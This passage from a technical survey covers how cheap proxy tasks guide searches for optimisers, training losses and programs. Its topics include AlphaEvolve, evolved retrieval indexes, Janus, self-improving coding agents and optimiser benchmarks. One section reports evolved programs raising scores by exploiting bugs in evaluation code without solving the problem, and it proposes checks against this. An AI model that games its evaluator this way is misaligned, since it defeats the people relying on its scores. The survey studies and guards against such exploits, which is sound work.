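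Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest combining ELO with µP, a set of rules for scaling a network's starting weights and step sizes with its width, so that settings found on a narrow network also suit a wide one. µLO (2024) had already applied these rules to learned optimisers to improve transfer. Huang and colleagues also believe that meta-training on a larger scale than four tiny tasks allow will be crucial for broader use.

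### Variety in other learned components

The variety of training tasks a learned component needs seems to depend on what it has to do. Lange and others (2023) meta-trained an evolution strategy, a rule for adjusting parameters by trying random changes. Training on a few classes of mathematical test function was enough for it to work on problems outside its training, including longer searches.

Learned rules for reinforcement learning seem to need a larger set of training environments. Oh and others (*Nature*, 2025) meta-trained the rule an agent uses to update its behaviour and predictions from experience. They compared a rule trained on 57 Atari games with one trained on those games plus three-dimensional mazes and games with randomly generated levels, 103 environments in all. The second rule did about as well on Atari and better on benchmarks that neither rule had been trained on. Its training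 set had both more environments and new kinds of environment, so the comparison can't show whether number or variety made the difference.

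## Program search by language models with cheap evaluators

In newer searches, a language model writes the changes to each program. Because the model was trained on text about code and machine learning, a search can test far fewer candidates and spend more compute on each. Full-scale tests still take too long in many cases, so researchers have again turned to small proxies. In a direct comparison from 2026, one proxy ranked one kind of program well but gave misleading results for another.

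### Edits by a language model

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search system from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the search may change and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Each cycle then runs as follows:

1. The system draws a parent program from its database, together with a few other programs as inspiration.
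2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model to improve the parent.
3. The model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a piece of the parent's code and gives the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits, runs the evaluation function on the new program and stores the program with its scores.

This is the usual cycle of selection and mutation, apart from the source of the edits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies the system to open problems in mathematics, calls the user's evaluator the fitness function.

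Unlike random edits, a language model's edits can draw on knowledge of which methods usually work better. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the parent program trains a small image classifier with Adam. The language model's reply adds three blocks of layers and switches to AdamW, with the explanation that AdamW is generally better.

The starting program can also limit the search. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used a similar system to improve existing solutions to ten programming contests. Scores rose by about 2.3% on average, but the changes stayed close to the original algorithms. The researchers suspect that the search overfits to its starting point.

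FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, used millions of samples from a language model, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so it can use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate each candidate. The search for Lion used at most 20 minutes on one chip per candidate.

Lange and colleagues reduced the number of evaluations further by rejecting near-duplicates. Their system turns each new program's code into a list of numbers and compares it with those of existing programs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. The search for Lion instead detected duplicates by comparing the calculations themselves. A check based on code similarity could reject an optimiser that differs from an earlier one only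 in an important constant.

### Staged evaluation in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve lets the user arrange tests in order of difficulty. A new program first runs on a small scale to catch faulty code, and it moves on to harder tests only if it does well enough on all the earlier ones. Novikov and colleagues call this an evaluation cascade.

AlphaEvolve searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. The best general method had needed 49 since 1969, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Its candidates were programs that look for such methods by gradient descent. AlphaEvolve ran each program from several random starting points and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

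After 15 mutations, the evolved program had a different optimiser, different starting values, added noise and new terms in its loss function. The search was therefore partly for a training procedure, but that procedure didn't have to work on a larger job, because it was scored on the problem the researchers wanted to solve. An exact calculation can also confirm that a method with 48 multiplications is correct, so the cascade could not have led the researchers to accept a wrong method, although it could still have discarded a good program.

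Google also sells access to AlphaEvolve, and its documentation recommends three tiers of tests. The first tier, described in Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, checks a program's syntax and security without running its main logic. Only programs that pass go on to the later tiers, which verify that they work and measure how well they perform.

For the second tier, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises returning the share of tests passed, so that a program passing four of five tests scores higher than one passing none. This guides the search before any program passes every test. It also makes the tests part of the fitness, so they have to rank incomplete programs sensibly.

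### A million-parameter proxy for a billion-parameter model

In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval*, Nian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evolved several parts of a document search system on a small proxy, then tested the results on the full-size model.

In generative retrieval, a language model answers a query by writing the code of a relevant document. A code is a short sequence of tokens, and similar documents share their first tokens. The model writes one token at a time and keeps only the most promising partial codes. If it drops a partial code, it can no longer reach any document whose code starts that way, so the system depends heavily on how the index assigns codes.

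The starting index program trains a small network that compresses a vector representing each document's meaning. It picks the closest of 256 stored vectors, subtracts it and repeats this twice with what remains. The three choices become three tokens. If documents receive the same three tokens, which Nian and colleagues call a collision, a fourth token separates them.

A language model with 31 billion parameters proposed edits to this program. The search first rejected programs with too many collisions. For each of the others, it trained a generator with about a million parameters, not counting its token tables, on two-thirds of the training data. Fitness was the generator's Recall@100, the share of relevant material found in its first 100 answers, on the remaining third. This generator was a proxy for the target, a pretrained model with a billion parameters. Training the proxy took 20 minutes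 and training the target took five hours on the same type of chip, so 100 candidates needed about 33 hours instead of 500.

To check the proxy, the researchers randomly sampled 20 programs from across a search that evolved the index and the collision handling together. They trained both generators with each of these programs and with the starting program. The Spearman correlation between proxy recall and target recall was 0.90, though mixing early and late programs may have raised it.

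The collision rate also predicted target recall among the 21 programs, with a Spearman correlation of −0.855, and measuring it requires no generator. But Nian and colleagues decided against using it as fitness. A program that assigned codes at random would produce few collisions, but its codes would give the generator no information about the documents. The correlation held among programs produced by a search for high recall, and a search for low collision rates would probably have destroyed it.

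The researchers then ran separate searches that could change different parts of the system. The table gives Recall@100 for selected programs on a collection of about 110,000 documents:

| What the search could change | Proxy | Target | Change on target, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting program) | 52.3% | 85.8% | – |
| Index | 61.5% | 87.4% | +1.6 |
| Collision handling | 52.7% | 85.7% | −0.1 |
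| Collision handling, after the index | 61.3% | 87.3% | +1.4 |
| Index and collision handling together | 64.4% | 90.6% | +4.8 |
| Training objective of the generator | 53.8% | 84.5% | −1.4 |
| Whole pipeline, including the objective | 62.9% | 76.1% | −9.7 |

The calculated Spearman correlation is 0.90 for the first five rows and 0.32 for all seven. A proxy score of about 62% corresponded to a small improvement when only the index had changed, but to a large loss when the whole pipeline could change.

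Evolved indexes also raised Recall@100 on two other collections, from 79.7% to 82.6% on a set of web search queries and by about 1.7 points on data from an online shop.

### When the search may change the training objective

Nian and colleagues tested five evolved programs from searches that could change the training objective, which is the loss that the generator minimises. Three came from searches that could change only the objective, and two came from searching the whole pipeline. All five did better than the starting system on the proxy and worse on the target. In the search over the whole pipeline, proxy recall rose from 52.1% to 62.9%, while target recall fell from 85.8% to 76.1%.

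Among the five programs, higher proxy recall tended to go with lower target recall (Spearman correlation −0.80). The researchers note that five programs are too few to claim significance. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation this low would still occur once in 15 cases. All five did worse on the target, which is stronger evidence, although programs from the same search may share much of their code.

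The largest loss comes from bias in the proxy scores, not luck. The winner fell almost ten points below the starting system, and a lucky winner should not fall that far when repeated training runs of the target differed by only about 0.2 points.

Nian and colleagues explain the difference by the roles of the index and the objective. The index determines the codes that the generator has to learn, which are the same for the proxy and the target. The objective determines how the generator learns them, and its effect can depend on the network's architecture, its earlier training and the training recipe. All three differed greatly between proxy and target. The proxy was a two-layer network that made ten passes over its data. The target was pretrained on a large amount of text, then made three passes over its data at one-tenth of the proxy's learning rate.

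Another difference in the set-up fits this explanation. The search ran every index program at its final size on the whole document collection, and only the generator was smaller. The best evolved index program contained a new training loss that pulls each document's representation towards the queries it answers. That loss carried over to the target system, where it trained the same index network. A loss for the generator, by contrast, had to work in a network about a thousand times larger than the one used to select it.

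An optimiser, like the generator's objective, acts inside the network that the proxy shrinks, so the correlation of 0.90 for index programs gives little reassurance about a search for update rules.

The explanation is untested, and the researchers list several reasons for caution. The searches had different starting points and ran for different numbers of steps, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each part. The proxy figures come from single evaluations. The search over the whole pipeline could also change the index and how the generator produces its answers, so the objective may not have caused the entire loss. A further experiment with a small pretrained model as the proxy could have shown whether pretraining or size mattered more.

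### Gains that carried over to larger models

Other evolved training losses have worked on larger models. Lange and colleagues evolved one for mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router keeps sending tokens to the same experts, the others learn little, so developers add a load-balancing loss that penalises uneven use.

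The proxy was a language model with 556 million parameters and 64 experts, eight of which processed each token. The search trained it on about two billion tokens for each candidate. Fitness combined the model's final prediction loss with a measure of how unevenly the router used the experts. The search started from a load-balancing loss already used to train popular open models, and ran for only 30 iterations because each evaluation was compute-intensive.

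The winner added a penalty for experts that receive almost no tokens. For each layer, it is

```
penalty = 0.1 · s · (sum over experts of max(0, 0.001 − f))
s = 0.5 + (1 − H / ln 64)
```

Here f is an expert's share of the tokens, which would be about 0.016 if all 64 experts received the same number. H is the entropy of the router's choices, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities. The factor s is 0.5 when the probabilities are even and rises to 1.5 when the router puts all the probability on one expert. The penalty is zero when every expert receives at least 0.1% of the tokens.

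Lange and colleagues then trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on almost 30 billion tokens, using three different weights for the load-balancing loss. They compared the evolved loss with the standard one on perplexity and seven benchmarks. The evolved loss did consistently better, and its advantage grew with the weight.

The added term is very small. By calculation, an expert that receives no tokens adds at most 0.00015 to a loss of about 1, so the main evidence for a real effect is that the results were consistent across the three weights. Only the search's best result was tested on the larger model, so the experiment shows one successful transfer but not how well the proxy ranked the other candidates.

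Several differences could explain why this loss transferred and the objectives of Nian and colleagues did not. The larger model had about five times as many parameters as the proxy, instead of a thousand times. Both models had the same kind of architecture and were trained from scratch on the same text collection. The search also ran for only 30 iterations, which left little opportunity to find losses that suited only the proxy.

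In another experiment, Lange and colleagues evolved a program that directs a language model through a mathematics problem in at most ten calls, without changing the model's training. They scored candidates with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on 30 competition problems from 2024. In the winning program, three "experts" propose solutions and others review and combine them. This program also improved the results of three stronger models. It helped on problems from 2023 and 2025 too, though less on those from 2023.

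### Updating the evaluator during the search

A proxy can also be a model that predicts the result of an expensive test. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how such a predictor can fail when it stays fixed. They trained one on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein to predict brightness from sequence, then ran a search to maximise its predictions. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9, which is an extremal failure.

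Their remedy, Janus, evolves the evaluators along with the candidates. A language model writes each evaluator as a short program, which may contain equations and conditions from the field in question. The system fits the program's adjustable constants to the real results collected so far. It then works in a loop:

- The language model proposes new candidates, and several evaluators score them. Evaluators that have recently made good recommendations for similar candidates have more influence.
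- The system sends some candidates to the real test. It prefers those with a high predicted score, but also gives weight to candidates on which the evaluators are uncertain and to those unlike any tested before.
- The real results change the influence of each evaluator. After a batch of results, the system refits the evaluators and rescores the waiting candidates. At intervals, the language model also writes new evaluators.

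In Janus, a candidate can join the population and become a parent only if it has a valid result on the real test. A wrong prediction can therefore waste a test or delay a good candidate, but a high predicted score alone cannot make a candidate a parent. Janus also sends some candidates to the real test without ranking them, in case all the evaluators share the same error.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that used no proxy and gave each candidate the real test. They counted the real tests that each needed to reach 99% of the second search's final improvement:

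| Task | Without a proxy | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing a queue in a network | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average reduction was 59.1%. Janus also reached a better final result on all five tasks, with three runs of each method. But a conventional statistical predictor, which estimated quality from the similarity of the programs' code, did worse than using no proxy on four of the five tasks.

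The table shows the benefit of the whole system. To measure the effect of evolving the evaluators alone, Liu and colleagues turned it off in two tasks. The final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% for the network queue and from 656% to 430% for separating light. The spread between runs was large in the second task, at about 120 and 77 points.

The standard version of Janus chooses evaluators mainly by whether their top few candidates include the best ones. Choosing them by rank correlation over all tested candidates instead reduced the improvement to 5.8% and 405%. This supports the concern that rank correlation gives too little weight to mistakes at the top of the list.

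The protein example motivated the method but was not one of the five tasks. The "real" tests in those tasks were simulations, some of which rely on further approximations. For batteries, the simulator runs 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, and a formula then predicts how many cycles the battery would last. None of the tasks involved training a neural network.

In a search for optimisers, the real test would be a training run on the target task. Janus needed between 3 and 100 real tests to reach the mark in the table. That many training runs may be practical for a medium-sized network but not for the largest language models. A search could use a middle-sized task as its "real" test, but that task would also be a proxy.

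### Faulty evaluators

The test with the small generator in the document experiment did measure how well a small generator could find documents. But sometimes a program gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring code, without doing well even on the small task.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, calls this "meaningless progress". Some programs raised their scores without solving the problem any better, for example by returning a type of data that the evaluation function was not written to handle and mistakenly scored highly. Such a program then becomes a likely parent, and its offspring can inherit the same behaviour.

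Scores can rise in the same way whether the evaluator's code has a bug or the proxy is implemented correctly but small. A researcher can fix a bug and rescore the stored programs. With a correct but small proxy, the researcher has to test candidates on a larger task or choose another proxy.

Testing programs on a series of larger tasks, as in the funnel behind Lion, may not expose a fault in the scoring code if every stage uses that code, because a program that exploits the fault will then score well at every size. Using a separately written evaluator or reading the winning program would be a better check. Simple checks on the type and range of a program's output can stop some of these exploits before they affect the search.

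### Whether an agent's score predicts its descendants

In an evolutionary search, a candidate matters both as a possible final design and as a parent of later candidates. Its role as a parent is especially important when the candidate is a coding agent that edits its own code, because each version writes the next. These agents are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

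*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with tests on coding benchmarks. The system keeps an archive of agents and chooses parents roughly in proportion to their scores, favouring those with few children so far. The rationale for using coding benchmarks is that self-modification is itself a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself.

Wang, Piękos and others questioned this assumption in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises their finding as a mismatch between an agent's benchmark performance and its potential for self-improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

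In an invented example, agent A solves 50% of the benchmark tasks, and its three descendants solve 45%, 44% and 41%. Agent B solves 45%, and its descendants solve 52%, 55% and 58%. Selecting by the agents' own scores would choose A. Selecting by the average over each clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, would choose B, with 52.5% against 45% for A.

The search estimates this value from the descendants it has tested so far. It adds up the successes and failures in each clade, uses them to draw a plausible success rate at random, and expands the clade with the highest draw. Draws vary more for a clade with three successes in four tests than for one with 30 in 40, so the search still sometimes expands clades with few tests.

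Wang, Piękos and others also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of each clade could simulate the Gödel machine. A real search has only estimates of these values, so the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the method as an approximation to that ideal.

The same idea could help a search for optimisers in which some useful designs start slowly but have strong descendants. The search would have to let these designs reproduce at least a few times, because the estimate depends on their descendants.

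## How proxy tasks are chosen and tested against the target

The most direct way to test a proxy is to train the same candidates on the proxy and on the target, then compare the two rankings. Researchers running a search rarely do this for more than a few candidates. For optimisers, the best evidence comes from benchmarks that train models of several sizes with known optimisers, most of them designed by hand.

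### The same optimisers at four model sizes

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, including Lion, on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. The training data ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. The paper measured an optimiser's speedup by how much less data it needed than AdamW to reach the same loss. If AdamW would need 14 billion tokens to reach the loss that another optimiser reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

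Some earlier papers had claimed speedups of twofold or more, often against a poorly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. They therefore tuned every optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. This would have taken too much compute for the 1.2-billion-weight model, so they extrapolated the settings with a formula fitted to the smaller models.

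After tuning, the highest speedup was about 1.4. The fastest designs, such as Muon and SOAP, were matrix-based, meaning they calculate the update for a whole weight matrix together. Their speedup was largest on the smallest model, fell to about 1.3 on the next two sizes and was about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, Muon no longer improved the average score on a set of language tasks, which was 66.98 against AdamW's 67.15. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights.

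The ranking of the designs carried over to larger models better than the size of their lead did. For models of up to 520 million weights, a proxy task using the smallest model would have led to the right family of optimisers but overstated its benefit. At 1.2 billion weights, a simple variant of AdamW with Nesterov momentum did about as well as Muon and SOAP, so the proxy's main finding no longer held.

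Training length also changed the ranking of the optimisers. Muon was best with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and another matrix-based design overtook it at eight times. The loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed more than once during training as the learning rate fell. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing optimisers only at the end of training, whereas a hurdle placed partway through a learning-rate schedule compares them earlier.

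*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) benchmarks a new optimiser, ADANA, against Muon and SOAP. ADANA starts behind both but gains on them as the amount of data grows, until it catches Muon and comes close to SOAP. A search that compared the three on short runs would have dropped ADANA.

Wen and colleagues found that Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster. Its disadvantage grew with model size, and they did not test it at 1.2 billion weights. This trend agrees with the results of Lion's designers, who found no gain in perplexity on their largest language models. Lion also needed a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same settings for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

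In one category of AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms run by MLCommons, entrants submit a range of settings along with their algorithm. The organisers try the same number of settings for every entry and measure the time to a fixed target. According to Wen and colleagues, Kasimbeg and others (2025) concluded from the competition that matrix-based optimisers and methods such as Nesterov momentum train faster than AdamW. Equal tuning favours designs whose good settings are easy to find. This seems reasonable in a search, since whoever uses the winner will have to tune it too.

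### Whether the lead really shrinks

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that the advantage of matrix-based optimisers fades with size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they found speedups of about 1.4 times for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the speedups quickly vanished as the models grew.

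The correct way to scale the learning rate with network width differs between optimisers. Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount. In a layer with eight times as many inputs, eight times as many small changes add up in each output, so the learning rate should be about eight times smaller. Muon's update already adjusts for the size of the matrix, so its learning rate can stay the same for a square matrix. If a researcher tunes both optimisers on a narrow network and keeps those learning rates on one eight times wider, Adam's steps become about eight times too large, while Muon's remain appropriate. Their ranking may then change for a reason that has little to do with their quality.

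Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 0.02/0.05, or 40%, in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide a 1.4× speedup.

Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full set of tuning runs at 1.2 billion weights, but only for AdamW. For Muon they extrapolated only the learning rate, whereas Qiu and colleagues also reduced the weight decay as networks became wider. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), describes the shrinking gains as occurring under the usual constant weight decay. It replaces weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update fixed. Muon with this rule was 20–30% faster than versions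 with weight decay on models of up to 1.2 billion weights.

The follow-up makes it more likely that the scaling of the settings caused much of the decline. But the two groups used different data and training lengths, and neither tested models larger than 1.4 billion weights, so the question remains open for the largest models.

Batch size can also change how optimisers rank. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two variants of AdamW beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster. Wen's group attributes most of the disagreement to batch size. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while theirs used at least 400,000. Gradients are noisier with small batches, which favours optimisers that average out noise. A proxy with small batches might therefore select for noise reduction that a large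 run doesn't need.

A winner may fail at full scale because the candidate itself is poor or only because its settings don't suit the larger task. Researchers can check by retuning it on that task. Qiu and colleagues' method takes a few lines of algebra for each optimiser, which is practical for ten finalists but not for 20,000 evolved programs.

### Very low learning rates for comparing data

Researchers who choose training data for language models have the same problem. They mix and filter text in different ways, train a small model on each version and use the best version for the large model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a slight change in the small model's learning rate can reverse the ranking of two datasets. One example compares a well-known collection of web text with a more heavily deduplicated version of it.

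Their remedy is to train the small model with a learning rate far below the normal one. They ranked 23 datasets using a model with 125 million weights, then again using a target with a billion, tuning the target's settings for each dataset. When the small model was trained at the usual learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly. At a rate at most one-thirtieth as large, the Spearman correlation between them rose above 0.95.

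For a single training step, the change in validation loss is approximately

```
change = −η·a + ½·η²·b
```

η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training and validation slopes align, and b measures the effect of curvature. When η is tiny, the second term hardly matters, so the ranking of datasets depends almost entirely on a. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 20, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 5. With η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.009 and B by about 0.008. With η = 0.05, A lowers it by 0.025 and B by 0.034, which reverses the ranking.

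This explains why a tiny learning rate gives a stable order, but not why that order should match the results of a well-tuned large model. In the example it doesn't. When each dataset gets its own best learning rate, A lowers the loss by at most 0.025 and B by at most 0.064, so the tiny rate picks the wrong dataset. The evidence for the match is mainly experimental, though Wang and colleagues also prove it for very wide random-feature models, a simplified kind of network in which training changes only the last layer.

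The remedy probably doesn't work when the search is for an optimiser. With a tiny η, the loss falls by about η times the sum, over all weights, of slope times update. The score then depends mostly on how the search measures the size of an update. Take two weights with slopes 3 and 1, and compare plain gradient descent with an optimiser that uses only the signs, as Lion does:

| Limit on the size of an update | Gradient descent | Signs only |
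|---|---|---|
| Total length of 1 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| No weight moves by more than 1 | 3.33 | 4.00 |

Each number is the fall in loss divided by η. Each rule scores best under one of the limits, and neither score can be used to judge long training runs. Optimisers differ largely in how they handle curvature and noise, and a tiny learning rate removes both effects. Wang and colleagues keep the optimiser fixed, so they don't claim otherwise.

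### Settings that change with scale

For some components, researchers know in which direction the best choice moves as the task gets larger. One example is the strength of data augmentation, the random changes to training images. In *RandAugment* (2019), Cubuk and others found that the best strength increases with the size of both the network and the training set, so a strength chosen on a small proxy is too weak for the target. They reduced the whole augmentation policy to two numbers, which left so few combinations that they could search on the target itself. Celo2's designers similarly left the step size to the user.

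The settings that matter most may also transfer worst. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used language models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights as proxies to tune the training of models with 7 to 14 billion. The learning rate affected accuracy most, but its best value transferred less well than the best values of settings with little effect. Learning rates above 0.000005 could look promising on the small model but make the large one overfit.

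Differences in network type are easier to deal with, because a search can use several types at once. In *Evolving Normalization-Activation Layers* (2020), Liu, Brock and others evolved EvoNorm, a family of layers that keep signals inside a network at a suitable scale. They trained each candidate layer in small versions of several image classifiers. In a tournament, a candidate could become a parent only if no rival did better in every classifier. This guards against layers that work in just one architecture, but not against layers that work only in small networks, because all the classifiers were small.

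### Choosing which examples to test on

When an evaluation consists of many separate questions, the search can save compute by using fewer of them. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a way to choose the questions for searches in which a language model rewrites prompts or programs. The selected questions should rank the candidates in the same order as the full set does.

Suppose a full set has four questions and there are three candidates:

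| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | right | right | right | right | 4 |
| Candidate B | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 |
| Candidate C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |

Question 1 can't help rank the candidates because they all get it right. Questions 2 and 3 give identical results, so using only those two leaves B and C tied. Questions 2 and 4 give the correct order with half the work.

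LEVI first runs a varied set of starting candidates on every question. It then builds the smaller set one question at a time, each time adding the question with the highest value of

```
0.5·R + 0.5·A − 0.15·C
```

R is the share of candidate pairs that the smaller set orders correctly, with part credit for some ties. A measures how much the scores on the chosen questions vary between candidates, and C measures how closely the new question's results resemble those of questions already chosen. In a test with 24 prompts and 150 problems, this way of picking a subset worked better than two others.

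LEVI chooses the questions using only the starting candidates, which can cause two problems. After many generations, the candidates may all solve the questions that once separated them, or differ in ways that no chosen question tests. A small starting set also gives few pairs of candidates for the questions to rank. Five candidates form only ten pairs, and among thousands of possible question subsets, some will rank all ten correctly by luck. A search could reduce both problems by periodically running a few recent candidates on the full question set and choosing the questions again.

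A proxy can give steady results and still be inaccurate. In *RAISE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied searches for systems that look up documents before answering. They varied the number of questions from 20 to 5,000 and repeated each search five times. Results varied a lot with 20 questions and became fairly stable at 100 to 200. Repeating the searches measures noise but not bias, so it doesn't test whether the proxy agrees with the full task.

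### Searching for the proxy itself

If some candidates already have full-scale results, a program can try many proxies and keep the one that best reproduces those results. GenNAS (Li, Hao and others, 2021) does this for architectures. It briefly trains each network to reproduce artificial signals such as waves, and searches for the mix of signals that best ranks a small sample of networks in order of their known accuracies.

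In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues at Meta (2026) use past experiments in the same way to predict whether a change to a recommendation model, such as a new layer or different inputs, will help at full scale. They can shrink the model or its training in six ways, including using less data, fewer layers or narrower layers. A program tries combinations of these on changes whose full-scale effect is already known, then keeps the combination with the smallest prediction error.

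They also count how often a proxy makes a harmful change look helpful, or the reverse. They advise rejecting a way of shrinking the model if this happens in more than 15–20% of cases. For the smaller of their two models, the rate was below 10%, and most of the errors involved changes with almost no effect.

Shrinking a model evenly seems to keep the proxy's score closer to the full model's. On a large model, the gap was 0.0056 after halving all the internal dimensions and 0.0090 after halving only those connected with the input tables. Halving all of them also saved more computation. The comparison only measured how close the scores were, so it doesn't establish that the evenly shrunken model is better at ranking changes.

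Wesanekar and colleagues train each change at only one reduced size. To improve the prediction, they estimate where its learning curve will end from the curves of earlier experiments, and reject the estimate if it is too uncertain. This cut the average error on the larger model by 57% and 67% for two of the three predicted quantities. Combining results from several sizes could reveal an advantage that shrinks with scale, but they leave this for future work.

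Choosing a proxy by its agreement with known results brings back the winner's overestimate, this time for the proxy. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, make the effect visible. They calculated 80 statistics of how well a language model predicts the words of an expert's solution, and used them to rank 18 models on six difficult benchmarks. The table compares choosing a proxy with all six benchmarks in view and choosing it on four benchmarks and testing it on the other two:

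| Proxy | All six benchmarks in view | Benchmarks held out |
|---|---|---|
| Best single statistic | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The numbers are average Spearman correlations. Someone with a new benchmark should expect correlations like those in the second column, though these may be slightly too high for new models because the 18 test models included the 60% used to choose the proxy. Patel and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random selections of models, and the spread was 0.06 for the combination of three.

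### How much a reported correlation proves

Chen, Xiao and colleagues support their small proxy with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80, both calculated from five randomly chosen settings. These values match the earlier example of five candidates with one swapped pair of neighbours. Of the 120 possible orders, five do at least this well, so a proxy that ranked settings at random would score 0.90 or higher about 4% of the time.

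A rough 95% interval shows how much the number of candidates matters. One common approximation transforms the correlation r to ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96·√(1.06/(n − 3)) for n candidates, and transforms the results back. For an observed Spearman correlation of 0.90 this gives:

| Candidates | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 to 0.99 |
| 21 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
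| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

The approximation is poor for five candidates, but so few candidates would not give a precise estimate with any formula. The second row corresponds to Nian and colleagues' check on their index programs, so the same 0.90 is much stronger evidence there. Neither interval accounts for bias from the choice of candidates. For example, the five settings came from a 200-fold range of learning rates, and a hopeless learning rate is easy to distinguish from a good one on a proxy task.

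With the settings chosen using the small model, the 7-billion-weight model scored 88.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 83.5% with the recommended settings and 86.9% with settings from a search that used no small proxy model. This result supports the method better than the correlation does, although it comes from one search on one task.

Noise on the target also complicates the calculation. If two candidates differ by less than repeated runs of the same candidate do, their order on the target is arbitrary, and even a perfect proxy would get it wrong half the time. Wesanekar and colleagues therefore exclude changes whose full-scale effect is within the noise. For one model, this left six of 14 changes, and the proxy ranked all six correctly. Across all 14, the correlation was 0.76 for the plain proxy and 0.80 with the predicted curves.

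The perfect score covers only six changes, but a random order would match it only once in 720 cases. The lower score is closer to conditions during a search, when nobody knows which differences are real and, in the later stages, most of them are small.

### A protocol for checking a proxy

Suppose a team is evolving optimisers and has enough compute for about 150 training runs on a task ten times the size of its proxy. If the final target is larger still, these runs test only part of the increase in scale, which is why the designers of Lion tested their programs on a series of larger tasks. The following steps combine the evidence so far, but the numbers are illustrative and the group sizes are a matter of judgement.

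1. Train the baseline optimiser four times on the larger task. If the standard deviation of the loss is 0.003, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0042, and the team can treat differences below about 0.0085 as ties. The need for a noise estimate is well supported, but the cut-off of two standard deviations is a convention.

2. Choose 48 candidates in four groups of 12: random programs that train without failing, random candidates from the last tenth of the search, the candidates with the highest fitness from that period, and candidates that the search dropped early. Theory supports separate groups, since a correlation can be high in a mixed sample and negative among late candidates. Evidence from tables supports leaving out failed programs, which can inflate a correlation on their own.

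3. Try three learning rates for each candidate on the larger task and keep the best, which brings the total to 148 runs. The optimiser benchmarks give strong evidence for tuning each candidate separately. Three values is a compromise, and they should be far enough apart to cover the change that a wider network requires.

4. Score each candidate a second time on the proxy with new random starting weights. If the two proxy scores disagree with each other, the search needs more repetitions or longer runs. If they agree with each other but not with the larger task, the proxy is biased and repetition won't help. This follows from the theory of noise and bias, and no experiment with evolved optimisers has tested it as a diagnostic.

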